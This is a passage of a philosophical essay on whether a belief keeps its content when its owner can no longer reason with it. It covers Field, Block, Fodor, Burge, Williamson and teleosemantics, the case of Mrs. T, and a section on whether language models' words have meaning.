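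Suppose we define conditional probability in the usual way, as P(A and C) divided by P(C). In the test, C can be any sentence, including A itself. Since P(A | A) is 1, P(B | A) must also be 1, and by the same reasoning so must P(A | B). Two sentences therefore pass only if the thinker is certain that they are either both true or both false. But this means that any two sentences she is certain of will pass. If she has no doubt that snow is white and that seven is a prime number, these have the same role for her. To separate them, we would have to ask how confident she is that seven is prime on the supposition that snow isn't white. The usual definition leaves this undefined, because it would mean dividing by zero, so we would have to treat conditional probability as basic.

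Block finds Field's account suggestive but doesn't adopt it. The account describes how a thinker's confidence shifts among hypotheses she already has, but not how she reasons her way to a new one when those fail. It also requires a great deal of memory. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of possible evidence would require a billion conditional probabilities, about the number of ways thirty sentences can be true or false. Nobody stores that many, so Field's roles must be an idealisation. Block leaves open whether to use idealised or actual reasoning. If we use actual reasoning, common mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads) may become part of what people's words mean.

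### From some inferences to all of them

Field's test compares two sentences in one person's mind. If we used it to compare two people, a single difference of opinion could make their sentences count as different. Suppose one person infers from "it's a tiger" that it is dangerous, and another doesn't. Block asks whether they mean the same thing by "tiger", and whether the disagreement would be of a different kind if one of them didn't even infer that it is an animal.

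Fodor thought that such questions push the theory into holism, the view that a state's content depends on its owner's whole network of beliefs. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, quotes Fodor's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. At least some of a belief's connections to other beliefs help to fix its content.
2. No principled line separates these connections from the rest, so either all of them fix its content or none do.
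3. Therefore all of them do.

If a belief's content depends on all its inferential connections, hardly any two people share a belief, because hardly any two people have all the same connections. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, defines the extreme form of this view as the claim that each thinker must have very many thoughts, and that the content of each must depend in part on the content of every other. It follows that two people can share one thought only if they share all their thoughts, and that someone who learns something new replaces every belief they had before. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held the extreme view, and argues that it contradicts itself.

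If every inference a sentence supports helps to fix its meaning, even changing one's mind becomes hard to describe. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block imagines someone who accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. Her change of mind alters what she infers from the sentence. On this view, that also changes the sentence's meaning, so she now rejects a different claim from the one she accepted.

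Fodor set out this argument to attack its first step. He agreed that the choice was between all and none, and he chose none. His atomism allows a mind with only one belief. Block objected to the second step. No principled line separates bald men from other men, but this doesn't make everyone bald. Block's reply shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it leaves open which inferences matter. Anyone who wants to use inferential roles to decide whether two beliefs are the same needs some answer to that question.

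### Choosing the inferences that count

The most direct answer is that only a privileged set of inferences fixes meaning. This set would include the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment". Philosophers traditionally drew the line using analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning alone. W. V. Quine argued that there is no clear line between analytic truths and other truths. Scientists test a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, and when a prediction fails, they can give up any of these, including assumptions from logic and mathematics. Experience can therefore count against any statement, at least in principle.

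There might also be too few analytic inferences to distinguish meanings. Block argues that if we keep only the inferences that seem to hold by meaning, "cat" ends up with the same meaning as "dog". Both words support "it's an animal", and "it can probably purr" is excluded because it doesn't seem to hold by meaning. A philosopher who took "feline" and "canine" as basic terms could use them to tell the words apart. But a theorist who thinks inferential roles fix the meaning of every term can't take any terms as basic.

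Some role theorists choose the privileged inferences by criteria that don't mention analyticity. Christopher Peacocke picks those that a thinker finds "primitively compelling", and Paul Horwich picks the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Both criteria still seem to require that anyone who has a concept be disposed to make the privileged inferences, a requirement that Timothy Williamson's counterexamples challenge.

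### Similar in what respect?

Harman and Block suggest replacing strict sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, perhaps along several dimensions. Stich came to a similar view by studying what people say about believers. Block compares this to replacing plain belief with degrees of belief. A woman may be 95% confident in each of twenty independent statements, and therefore only about 36% confident that all twenty are true. If we could describe her only as believing or disbelieving, she would seem to believe each statement but disbelieve their conjunction, and degrees of belief remove this contradiction. Degrees of similarity might also help with Bernini, because the sentence she rejects is very similar in meaning to the one she accepted.

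Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask in what respect the similarity is supposed to hold. We can't measure it by counting the beliefs two people share, because on a holistic view it is hard to see how they could share any. Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions of similarity or explained how they relate to each other.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether different models arrange the same sentences in similar ways internally. The researchers built groups of one anchor sentence and 50 neighbours, and kept one property constant within each group. In some groups the neighbours express the same proposition as the anchor in different words. In others they share its syntax but not its meaning, or describe the same relations among different people and things. A comparison of this kind specifies how the sentences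 are alike. But someone must first decide which sentences express the same proposition, so it can't establish what sameness of content is.

David Lewis offered a looser standard that doesn't require a measure of similarity. Suppose three inferences are closely linked to the meaning of "if". Lewis would let a symbol mean *if* when it supports at least two of them. People could then disagree about one inference and still share the concept. Block warns that more than one meaning might fit such a loose description. Two people who each accept two of the three inferences may agree on only one. Someone also still has to decide which three belong on the list.

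### Two factors

Two-factor theories divide meaning into an internal role and a relation to the outside world. Their defenders were responding to Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, which looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A man on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth reason in the same way with the word "water", but the man is thinking about H2O and his duplicate about XYZ. So the reasoning inside their heads doesn't determine what they are thinking about.

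In Block's version of the story, both men notice that their trousers are on fire and jump into the nearest pool. He argues that their thoughts must share something that explains why they do the same thing, and he identifies this with their shared internal role. The second factor connects each thought to things in the world, for example by a causal chain.

Role theorists can use this to answer some cases that seem to require strict sameness. Helen Keller became blind and deaf as a small child, so her evidence about water was very different from most people's. Fodor thought that a role theory couldn't explain how he and Keller could mean the same thing by "Water tastes great". Block replies that a two-factor theorist can explain this as Fodor does, by saying that they were both thinking about water. The internal factor may still vary from person to person as much as the holist fears, but people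 can share a thought's reference without sharing its role.

Harman instead uses a single factor that extends beyond the body. For him, part of what makes a concept the concept of red is its use in perceiving red things. Block suspects that this is really a two-factor theory. He imagines a traveller from Earth who lands in a lake of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water". The traveller's word now has a perceptual connection to XYZ, which would seem to make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he has to appeal to what the traveller normally refers to. Block argues that removing the parts of Harman's roles that lie outside the body leaves the internal factor, and that the removed parts look like a theory of reference.

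Fodor's main objection is that nothing holds the two factors together. He describes a thought whose causal connections make it true if dogs are animals, while its inferential role makes it true if grass is purple. Senor replies that Fodor has misrepresented the theory, because for Block neither factor gives the thought a complete content by itself, so there aren't two contents to conflict. This answers the charge of contradiction, but Fodor and Lepore also object by asking why a sentence couldn't have the role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. In 1997 Block answered that his theory doesn't restrict which roles can go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces the same question.

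Block could also have appealed to his 1986 view that a word's internal role determines how its reference depends on its surroundings. The role of "I", for instance, makes it refer to whoever uses it. If the role of "water" likewise makes it refer to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, the word presumably couldn't refer to a number anywhere, and Fodor and Lepore's strange sentence would be impossible. But Block would then have to explain how a set of inferences can restrict a word's reference to liquids of a certain sort, when the theory was supposed to leave reference to the other factor.

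### The rattling snake

People can understand sentences they have never heard, apparently because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Philosophers call this compositionality. Fodor and Lepore object that inferential roles don't combine in this way. Someone who thinks rattling snakes are especially dangerous will infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake". She might not infer it from "This is rattling" or "This is a snake", so the role of "rattling snake" doesn't seem to come from the roles of "rattling" and "snake".

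Block replies that role theorists who accept a privileged set of inferences can leave the inference about danger out of the meaning, while holists can include it in the meanings of "rattling" and "snake" from the start. Block represents a word's meaning as a pair ⟨X, Y⟩, where X is the set of inferences to sentences that contain the word and Y is the set of inferences from them. These sets already cover sentences about rattling snakes, so the meaning of such a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, as compositionality requires.

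The holist's reply technically meets the requirement, but it does little to explain how anyone understands a new sentence, because the meaning of "snake" already includes the role of every sentence about snakes. Block admits that his pairs aren't a theory of how people learn or process language, which he considers a task for psychologists.

### Roles without reference in language models

Inferential role semantics has attracted some people who think language models' words have meaning, because a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with most of what the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't learn meanings. They compared it to an octopus that learns to use words by listening in on two people's conversation, and argued that it couldn't pick out a coconut however well it used the word "coconut".

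Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference often isn't what gives a word its meaning. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house, or exist only online. Nobody learned the term by considering all these objects. They are all stamps because of their connection to payment, letters and delivery. A model that has learned that people attach stamps to letters to have them delivered has part of the concept, though Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it has the whole concept. They treat reference as one aspect of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others.

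They also explain how a model could learn roles from text alone. People's reasoning produced the text, so it carries traces of how their concepts are related, much as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill treat whether a given model has learned these relations as an empirical question about how its internal states interact, which we can't answer by looking at the training data or the prediction objective. But much of their evidence concerns similarity rather than inference. One study they cite found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the structure of colour space. This shows that the model represents similar colours in similar ways, but a role theory of meaning also needs inferences, and the study doesn't show that the model would infer "coloured" from "red".

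*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* grants, for the sake of argument, that a model's use of "and" follows the introduction and elimination rules, but denies that the model therefore means *and*. An electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern, since its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, yet the voltages might stand for anything or nothing. The paper argues that the rules give "and" a meaning only if the sentences it joins already express propositions, and that a language model's sentences don't.

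If a high voltage stands for "false" instead of "true", a gate that computes *and* computes *or* instead, so the pattern alone doesn't determine which word the gate embodies. A role theorist can answer that the rules for "and" concern what a thinker accepts, and that a gate doesn't accept anything. On this view, the sentences that "and" joins would get their contents from their own roles, as "force" and "mass" get theirs together. The argument rules this out only by relying on its separate case that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, which a role theorist need not accept. The remaining dispute is whether a model has states that amount to accepting a sentence, which the rules could then govern.

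The same paper argues that a model can't distinguish the two meanings of "bat", because it encodes the word in the same way in texts about animals and texts about cricket. The encoding is the same only where the word enters the network. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explains that transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent each word according to its context. The two uses of "bat" can therefore have different roles in later layers.

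Arai and Tsugawa use Brandom's theory to interpret language models. They think it suits models because it starts from norms and inferences among speakers rather than a relation between words and the world. They find a source of norms in the training stage where people rank a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. They reject a truth-conditional theory partly because it would make the models' language meaningless, which they find counterintuitive, but this won't persuade anyone who already thinks the models' language is meaningless. They also acknowledge serious tensions between Brandom's theory and how models process language, which involves operations on numbers below the level of words and sentences.

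Brandom's commitments may be harder for a model to have than Block's causal roles. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Brandom's kind of inferentialism requires an agent who can give and ask for reasons and whom others can hold responsible. It argues that people use models within this practice, but the models don't take part in it. *Asymmetric Communication* similarly concludes that models produce candidate moves and humans decide what standing those moves have. Neither objection affects the causal version of the theory, because a state can cause other states without anyone being responsible for it.

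### Meaning as what comes next

Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turned a related idea into a method of measurement. They identify the meaning of a text, for a given model, with how likely the model considers every possible continuation. Let M(t | s) be the score that the model gives to continuation t after text s, averaged over its tokens so that long continuations aren't at a disadvantage. Two texts u and v mean the same to the model if

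M(t | u) = M(t | v) for every continuation t.

No one can check every continuation, and exact equality would be rare. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled twenty continuations of each text, up to twenty tokens long, and scored each of the forty after both texts. The distance between the texts is the average difference between the logarithms of the two scores. For example, a continuation that scores 0.4 after one text and 0.1 after the other contributes a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39.

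They compared these distances with people's similarity ratings for pairs of sentences. With the language model Falcon-7B, the average correlation across seven sets of sentences was 65.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The best alternative they tested on the same model used the likelihood of one sentence given the other and reached 47.5. Comparing only the model's predictions for the next token reached 22.4, since a word like "The" is likely after almost anything.

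Liu and colleagues also tested more directly whether their method captures inference, which agreement about similarity doesn't show. They used pairs of sentences in which one entails the other, and the task was to identify which sentence entailed the other. Their method beat chance by 15.7%. This result is much less impressive than the agreement about similarity, but it is more relevant to a theory on which inferences fix meaning.

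The method resembles Field's test in reverse. Field supposes C and asks how confident the thinker is in A, whereas Liu and colleagues start with the sentence and ask what comes after it. If the numbers were ordinary degrees of belief, the direction wouldn't matter, because two sentences that the thinker doesn't rule out would pass either test only if she was certain that they had the same truth value. Substituting the sentences themselves for C or t shows this.

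But a model's predictions about text aren't degrees of belief in what the text says. "The physician has arrived" and "The doc's here" may report the same event, yet people tend to continue them in different styles, so a good model will predict different continuations. And a conclusion too obvious for anyone to write down can get a low score even though it follows. The distance does give Fodor and Lepore a definite respect in which sentences can be similar, but it mixes differences in inference with differences in tone and topic. A closer counterpart to Field's test would measure how confident a model is in each of two claims after it is given different pieces of evidence, as Li and colleagues did with their records of coin tosses.

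## Can a state keep its content when its owner cannot reason with it?

If inferences fix what a belief is about, that would explain why most people say that Mrs. T lost hers. Other theories make content depend on things that a failing memory might leave alone, such as a causal relation to the world, the way other people speak, or a state's history. On these theories, a person might draw no conclusions from a belief and still have it. Most of these theories make it easier to say that Mrs. T has her belief than that Paul, the man with one sentence of future science in his head, has his, although neither can infer much from the sentence.

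### How horses get into thoughts

Fodor's atomism makes the boldest claim, that having one concept never requires having any other (quoted in Stainton and Viger 2000). *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob 2020) gives two of Fodor's examples. Water is necessarily H2O, but a person can have the concept of water without the concept of H2O. Two is necessarily prime, but a child can have the concept of two without the concept of a prime. By the same reasoning, Mrs. T could have the concept of assassination without the concept of death, even though nobody can be assassinated without dying.

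According to Jacob, Fodor wanted psychology to have laws about what people do when they share a belief, and he thought holism threatened such laws. He also thought holism led to relativism, which he said he hated. He agreed with Quine that no statement is true by meaning alone, and concluded from this that no concept is connected in meaning to any other.

Something else must then give a concept its content, and Fodor's answer is a lawful causal relation to the thing it represents. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), a review of Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987), explains how he built up the theory. Fodor assumed that people think in mental symbols. On what he called the Crude Causal Theory, a symbol means *horse* if all horses, and only horses, cause it to occur. That can't be right as it stands, because the horses of ancient Athens don't make anyone today think "horse",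 and a cow sometimes does when someone mistakes it for a horse. If every cause of the symbol counted towards its meaning, the symbol would mean *horse or cow*, and the person who took the cow for a horse would have made no mistake.

Fodor's remedy for mistakes is called asymmetric dependence. A cow can make someone think "horse" only because horses do. Two conditionals express this:

- If cows didn't cause "horse" thoughts, horses still would.
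- If horses didn't cause "horse" thoughts, cows wouldn't either.

The link from cows to the symbol depends on the link from horses to the symbol, but not the other way round, so the symbol means *horse* and the thought about the cow is false. This account does not rely on the notion of meaning or on anything the thinker infers about horses.

To account for horses that nobody meets, Fodor specified circumstances in which a thing would produce the symbol. These are easiest to specify for colours, which require little more than working eyes pointed in the right direction. Protons are harder because nobody sees them. A physicist sees a red mark on a photographic plate, works out that a proton caused it, and thinks "proton". The physicist's theory helps connect the proton to the thought, but for Fodor the theory isn't part of the thought's content. Protons only have to produce the thought reliably,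 by any route, so someone who believes that protons are alive can still have the concept of a proton.

If thoughts were distinguished only by what they refer to, some different thoughts would count as the same. Senor retells Fodor's example of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta and didn't want to marry his mother, though she was the same woman. *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) explains that atomists can separate the two desires because they sort concepts by the form of the mental symbol as well as by its reference.

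In his chapter on holism, Fodor objected to the lesson that Stich drew from the case of Mrs. T. If she lost her belief about the assassination because she forgot that assassinated people are dead, it follows that the belief depends on at least one other, but not that it depends on all of them. Aydede (1993) makes the same objection in *Syntax, Content and Functionalism*, and adds that the forgotten beliefs in Stich's examples are all closely connected to the one in question. The examples don't suggest that Mrs. T would lose the belief by forgetting something unrelated, such as where she had left her knitting.

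This is a good reply to the holist, but an atomist needs to say more, because atomism doesn't allow the belief to depend on even one other belief. Fodor therefore has to say either that Mrs. T still has the belief or that she lost it for some reason other than the loss of her inferences. For example, her illness might have broken the causal link between assassinations and her symbol for them.

### The man with arthritis in his thigh

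Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. He tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

He seems to have had a false belief about arthritis. If his own inferences fixed his concept, he would have been thinking of some other disease that can occur in thighs, and his fear might have been true. Burge then imagined a community in which doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. A man there has the same body and history, and says the same words to his doctor. Burge held that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis and that his fear may well be true. Since the two men are alike on the inside, the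 difference must come from how the people around them use the word.

On this view, a speaker can share a concept while denying part of its dictionary definition, as long as he defers to people who know better. Cornwell (2002), in *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, gives the example of someone who thinks of diamonds only as hard, colourless, sparkling stones. That description fits cubic zirconia and leaves out blue diamonds, but the speaker still means diamonds, because mineral experts settle what the word applies to. Cornwell points out that experts can be wrong too. If earlier experts had denied that blue diamonds were diamonds, they would have been mistaken. Deference explains how most people's words get their reference, but it leaves open what fixes the reference of the experts' own words.

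On Burge's view, Mrs. T might have kept the concept of assassination because the people around her used "assassinated" correctly. The same goes for Stich's son, who can rely on physicists for the meaning of "E = mc²". Paul has nobody to rely on, because the people who understand his sentence haven't been born yet.

Burge didn't think deference could make up for every misunderstanding. If someone uses "orangutan" for a fruit drink, we don't conclude that he believes he has been drinking orangutans. The arthritis patient's case is very different, because he is right about most aspects of his illness. The only thing Mrs. T had right about assassination was that it had happened to McKinley.

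### Vixens and Republicans

Even atomists tend to accept that inferences fix the meaning of logical words, according to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content*. Timothy Williamson rejects this exception, arguing in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that a person can understand a word without accepting any particular sentence or inference that contains it.

Williamson describes two native English speakers who don't accept "Every vixen is a vixen", which is as good a candidate as any for a sentence that everyone who understands it must accept. Peter thinks that a sentence beginning "Every vixen" implies that there are vixens, and he rejects this one because he believes a conspiracy theory on which foxes don't exist. Stephen has a theory about vague words on which some distant ancestors of foxes were borderline cases, so that it is neither true nor false that they were vixens. His logic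 doesn't count a generalisation as true if it has instances like that, so he doesn't accept the sentence either. Both men learned English in the usual way and get on well in conversation. Other people find their opinions odd but don't doubt that they know what "every" means.

Williamson also gives a real example. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". One concerns the 1980 American presidential election. Shortly before it, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third.

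1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. Therefore, if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

People had good reason to believe the first two statements but not the third, because if Reagan had lost, Carter would almost certainly have won. McGee concluded that modus ponens isn't strictly valid. He may be wrong, but he clearly understands "if".

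Paul Boghossian, who thinks that some inferences are part of having a logical concept, replies that these cases show less than Williamson claims. McGee objects to modus ponens only where one conditional contains another, and accepts it for simple conditionals. A role theorist can therefore say that having the concept requires only the simple inferences. Boghossian also asks Williamson what understanding "if" consists in, if not a readiness to reason in such ways. Williamson answers that a speaker can make up for unusual views on one point by being orthodox on many others.

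Williamson's argument doesn't help Mrs. T much. A belief can keep its content without any one of its usual inferences, but not without all of them. The argument does protect someone who thinks that assassinated politicians live on in secret, because that person rejects the inference from "assassinated" to "dead" but still knows what other people mean by both words. Mrs. T had nothing left to make up for the inferences she had lost. Paul can reason well with "if" and "every", but that doesn't tell him what a negentropy flower is.

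### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories say that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what it, or the mechanism that produces it, was selected to indicate. This selection can happen through evolution or learning. Cornwell follows Ruth Millikan in treating a concept as a skill for tracking something and gathering information about it. On this view, two people have the same concept if they track the same thing, even if they recognise it differently.

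Cornwell imagines a boy called Ahab whose father tells him that whales are gigantic sea creatures and corrects him when he points at a porpoise. At first Ahab uses the description to work out what he is seeing. Later he recognises whales at once, partly by features he couldn't describe. His skill has improved but is still the same skill, as when a child gets better at riding a bicycle. Cornwell counts it as a concept of whales because Ahab has it as a result of the thoughts about whales it has produced, not because it is reliable now.

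On a teleosemantic theory, a state's content depends on its function, and a thing can have a function it no longer performs. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even if it can't. If Mrs. T's state acquired the function of recording McKinley's assassination in 1901, it may have kept that function until her death. Paul's sentence got into his head by accident, so it has no function and therefore no content. The theory can thus explain why the two cases differ, even though the sentences are equally useless to their owners.

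Cornwell identifies a concept with the skill, not with the mental symbols the skill produces. Mrs. T could no longer tell an assassination from anything else, so she might have lost the concept but kept a record it had produced. The record could still be about McKinley's assassination even if she couldn't think about it, much as a dead collector's labels are still about his butterflies. Her *state* would then have kept its content, but it wouldn't follow that *she* believed anything. Fodor would have rejected this account, since Jacob reports that he vehemently objected to explaining content by biological function.

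| What the theory appeals to | Mrs. T | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful causal relation (Fodor) | Keeps the content if assassinations would still cause her symbol | Has no content for the new terms, since nothing they refer to would cause his symbols |
| The community's usage (Burge) | Keeps it if she still defers | Has nobody to defer to |
| General competence, with no particular inference required (Williamson) | Wouldn't lose it by forgetting one inference, but has lost nearly all of them | Has no competence with the new terms |
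| Function (Millikan, Cornwell) | Her state may keep it, but her skill has gone | Has none, because the sentence arrived by accident |

### Deferring and repeating

Burge's theory supports crediting Mrs. T with the belief only if she still defers to other speakers about what her words mean. Using the same words as they do isn't enough, since a recording of her voice would contain those words too. Her conversation with Stich gives some evidence that she did defer. When he asked whether an assassinated person dies, she said that she used to know and had forgotten. She treated the question as having a right answer and didn't invent one.

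The arthritis patient did more than this. When corrected, he dropped one belief, kept the others and asked a new question. Mrs. T seems willing to defer but unable to use what she is told. If someone tells her that an assassination is a kind of killing, she may well ask what killing is. If the answer is that it makes people die, the explanation uses a word she has forgotten. She could go on accepting definitions like this without changing her expectations, for instance about whether McKinley might visit her.

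We can also believe that a sentence is true without believing what it says. Suppose a retired engineer finds a note in her own handwriting that reads "The flange coefficient is 0.3". She knows she was always careful, so she is sure the note is correct, but she has forgotten what a flange coefficient is. It would be misleading to say only that she believes the coefficient is 0.3. Mrs. T may have been in much the same position with her sentence about McKinley, and so is Stich's son before he has studied any physics. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor denies that having a concept requires either recognising instances or seeing which inferences are valid. He thinks that having a concept is being able to think about the things it applies to "as such". But it's hard to tell whether Mrs. T could think about assassinations as such or could only produce the word for them, and Fodor has ruled out the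 usual ways of checking.

### How an assassination could still reach her

On Fodor's theory, her state keeps its content only if assassinations would still cause her to think "assassinated". When she was well, she might have thought this after reading a report, seeing a shooting, or hearing that a president had died of his wounds and concluding that he had been assassinated. By the end of her life, nearly all these routes were closed because they depended on her knowing that assassination involves killing. She could still hear someone use the word, and Fodor could accept this route. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he compared relying on experts to using an instrument, which can connect a thinker to things she can't detect herself.

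But if the word is the only route left from assassinations to Mrs. T's symbol, Fodor's asymmetric dependence test seems to give the awkward result that the symbol stands for the word. She would think "assassinated" on hearing the word even if English speakers had always used it for promotions, but if she stopped responding to the word, assassinations would no longer trigger the symbol. The link from assassinations to her symbol therefore depends on the link from the word, and not the reverse. A healthy speaker avoids this result because assassinations can trigger her symbol by other routes.

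If this is right, an atomist can agree with most people about Mrs. T. Her knowledge about death helped keep the symbol "assassinated" connected to assassinations, as the physicist's theory connects "proton" to protons, but it was never part of the symbol's content. The atomist would then have to admit that some knowledge is needed in practice, though perhaps no particular piece of it.

Jones and colleagues argue that a causal link can be reliable and still give a symbol the wrong content. In their example, a proton detector washes ashore on a remote island whose people believe in many gods. Its red light goes on whenever a proton hits it. The chief priest announces that the light is a sign of the god Jaf, and the islanders start to think "Jaf" whenever it shines. Protons now reliably cause the islanders' symbol, so it appears to meet Fodor's condition for meaning *proton*. Jones and colleagues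 call this preposterous, though they aren't sure Fodor would mind, since he accepted that people can have crazy theories about protons. An atomist might object that the islanders respond to the light only because they already had other signs of Jaf. But Jaf doesn't exist, so those signs can't give the symbol a different meaning by linking it to him.

The reviewers also attack asymmetric dependence directly. Suppose a film studio disguises a donkey so well that a man takes it for a horse even after a careful look. The reviewers think that if disguised donkeys didn't make him think "horse", horses wouldn't either, because the most likely way to break the link from the donkeys is to damage his eyesight or his thinking, which would also break the link from horses. On Fodor's account, his symbol would then mean *horse or disguised donkey*. Fodor could reply that we should instead imagine the man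 learning to detect the disguise. But Fodor would need a reason for choosing that situation, and he couldn't appeal to the man's symbol meaning *horse*.

### A belief that does nothing

If Mrs. T's state does keep its content, an atomist can say that it no longer guides her because she has almost nothing left to combine it with. As in the story of the red and green buttons, she can still draw a conclusion from it when someone supplies another premise. In a passage that Aydede quotes, Stich imagines someone telling her, "If McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio." She replies, "Well, then, he is buried in Ohio."

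Jacob objects that, if atomism is true, content plays no causal role in what people think and do. On Fodor's account, mental processes respond only to the form of symbols, as a computer's do. Mrs. T would reach the same kind of conclusion about Ohio if both sentences contained a made-up word in place of "assassinated". Any relation between her symbol and real assassinations has no effect on her reasoning. Fodor thought that psychological laws could still mention content, because they hold only when other things are equal and because processes that respond to form carry them out. People who believe that a man was assassinated do normally believe that he is dead. An atomist can explain why Mrs. T is an exception, but the explanation relies on her missing beliefs, not on the content that her state supposedly kept.

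Aydede raises a related problem for Stich's claim that the state kept its causal potential. General rules of logic apply equally to every sentence of the same form, so they don't distinguish "McKinley was assassinated" from "McKinley was promoted". To tell the two apart by the effects they would have, we need more specific inferences, such as the one from "someone was assassinated" to "someone is dead". A person might make that inference by using a stored belief or by following a special rule. Either way, Mrs. T no longer made it, so Aydede concludes that a theory of causal potential doesn't determine which state she was in.

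Stich can answer that the pattern would return if someone restored her old beliefs. But if we gave her the belief that promoted people are dead, "McKinley was promoted" would show the same pattern. We have to choose which beliefs to give her, and the obvious reason for choosing her old ones is that she once had them. The theory was supposed to consider only what a state would do, but it seems to rely on the state's history, as teleosemantic theories openly do.

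In the review, Stich and his co-authors also complain that the extreme holism Fodor attacks is a straw man, since Stich required only *similar* surrounding beliefs. Two opera lovers can both believe that Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi, even if only one of them cares what a certain broadcaster thinks. On this milder view, the problem in Mrs. T's case was how much she had forgotten, so Fodor's point that not every belief matters is not an objection to it.

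Stich's other criticism of Fodor makes the case of Mrs. T look less typical. Fodor had conceded that ordinary content, which differs between Earth and Twin Earth, doesn't suit a scientific psychology. He proposed replacing it with "narrow" content, a rule that gives a thought's ordinary content for each setting the thinker might be in. The two duplicates' water thoughts share this rule but are about different liquids. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, a 1991 essay, Stich (2011) replies that narrow content groups together states that behave very differently. His example, in which Helen Keller is one of the believers, is much like that of the blind and sighted women who both believe there is a cat in the next room. Stich adds that we readily ascribe the same content to good and bad reasoners, and even to some people whose reasoning is pathological.

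By Stich's own account, ordinary content often survives large differences in reasoning. Jones and colleagues say that common sense will ascribe the thought that a fat cat is on the mat even to another cat. The observing cat presumably infers very little from this thought, but it can see its rival and may chase it off the mat. Mrs. T had no such contact with assassinations to make up for the inferences she couldn't draw. Perhaps people ascribe a belief only when its owner can use it in some way, and look for inferences when there is no other use.

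The review ends with a doubt about how anyone could settle the matter. Philosophers usually test a theory of content against people's judgements about cases, and judgements about Jaf depend on the beliefs that surround the word. If Fodor sets such judgements aside because he rejects holism, it isn't clear what would count as getting content right. In *Psychosemantics* he had written that "squabbling about intuitions strikes me as vulgar". Stich later said in *Replies to Critics* that his 1983 arguments against using content in science no longer convinced him, and he took seriously Fodor's charge that he had misdescribed the common-sense notion of belief. He may well have misdescribed it, but the people who told him that Mrs. T no longer believed McKinley was assassinated weren't relying on his description.

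## Is a state that is cut off from inference still a belief?

Even if Mrs. T's state was still about McKinley's assassination, it may not have been a belief. People have a lot of information in their minds that they don't believe in any ordinary sense, and one mark of such information is that they can't reason with it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich called states "subdoxastic" if they help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves.

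### Grammar, dots and pupils

Suppose someone who has never studied grammar sees a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and learns to apply the two labels. She can then classify new sentences consistently, but she can't say how she does it. Her mind presumably stores information about the grammar of her language and uses it to reach each verdict. She believes her verdicts, but it would be odd to say that she also believes the rules behind them, since she wouldn't recognise those rules if a linguist read them out.

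Stich takes another example from Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each of a viewer's eyes a copy of the same random pattern of black and white dots. When the copies were identical, viewers saw no depth. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. The viewers' visual systems must have registered the mismatch between the two images, but the viewers themselves knew only that some dots looked nearer than others.

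In a third case, the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but most couldn't point to any difference between the two.

Stich thinks we refuse to call these hidden states beliefs because they lack two features. The first is access to consciousness. A person who believes something and wants to cooperate will say so when asked. Even if she is temporarily paralysed or wants to mislead, the question will normally bring the belief to mind. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by supposing that some mechanism blocks the access their owners would otherwise have. As far as anyone knows, no such mechanism blocks our access to the rules of grammar.

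Hess's men are a harder case, because some of them might have noticed the pupils if he had told them where to look, and we are unaware of most of our ordinary beliefs until someone asks. Stich replies that asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had, while asking the men about the pupils prompts them to form a new one. He needs the second feature, which he calls inferential integration, to justify treating the two cases differently.

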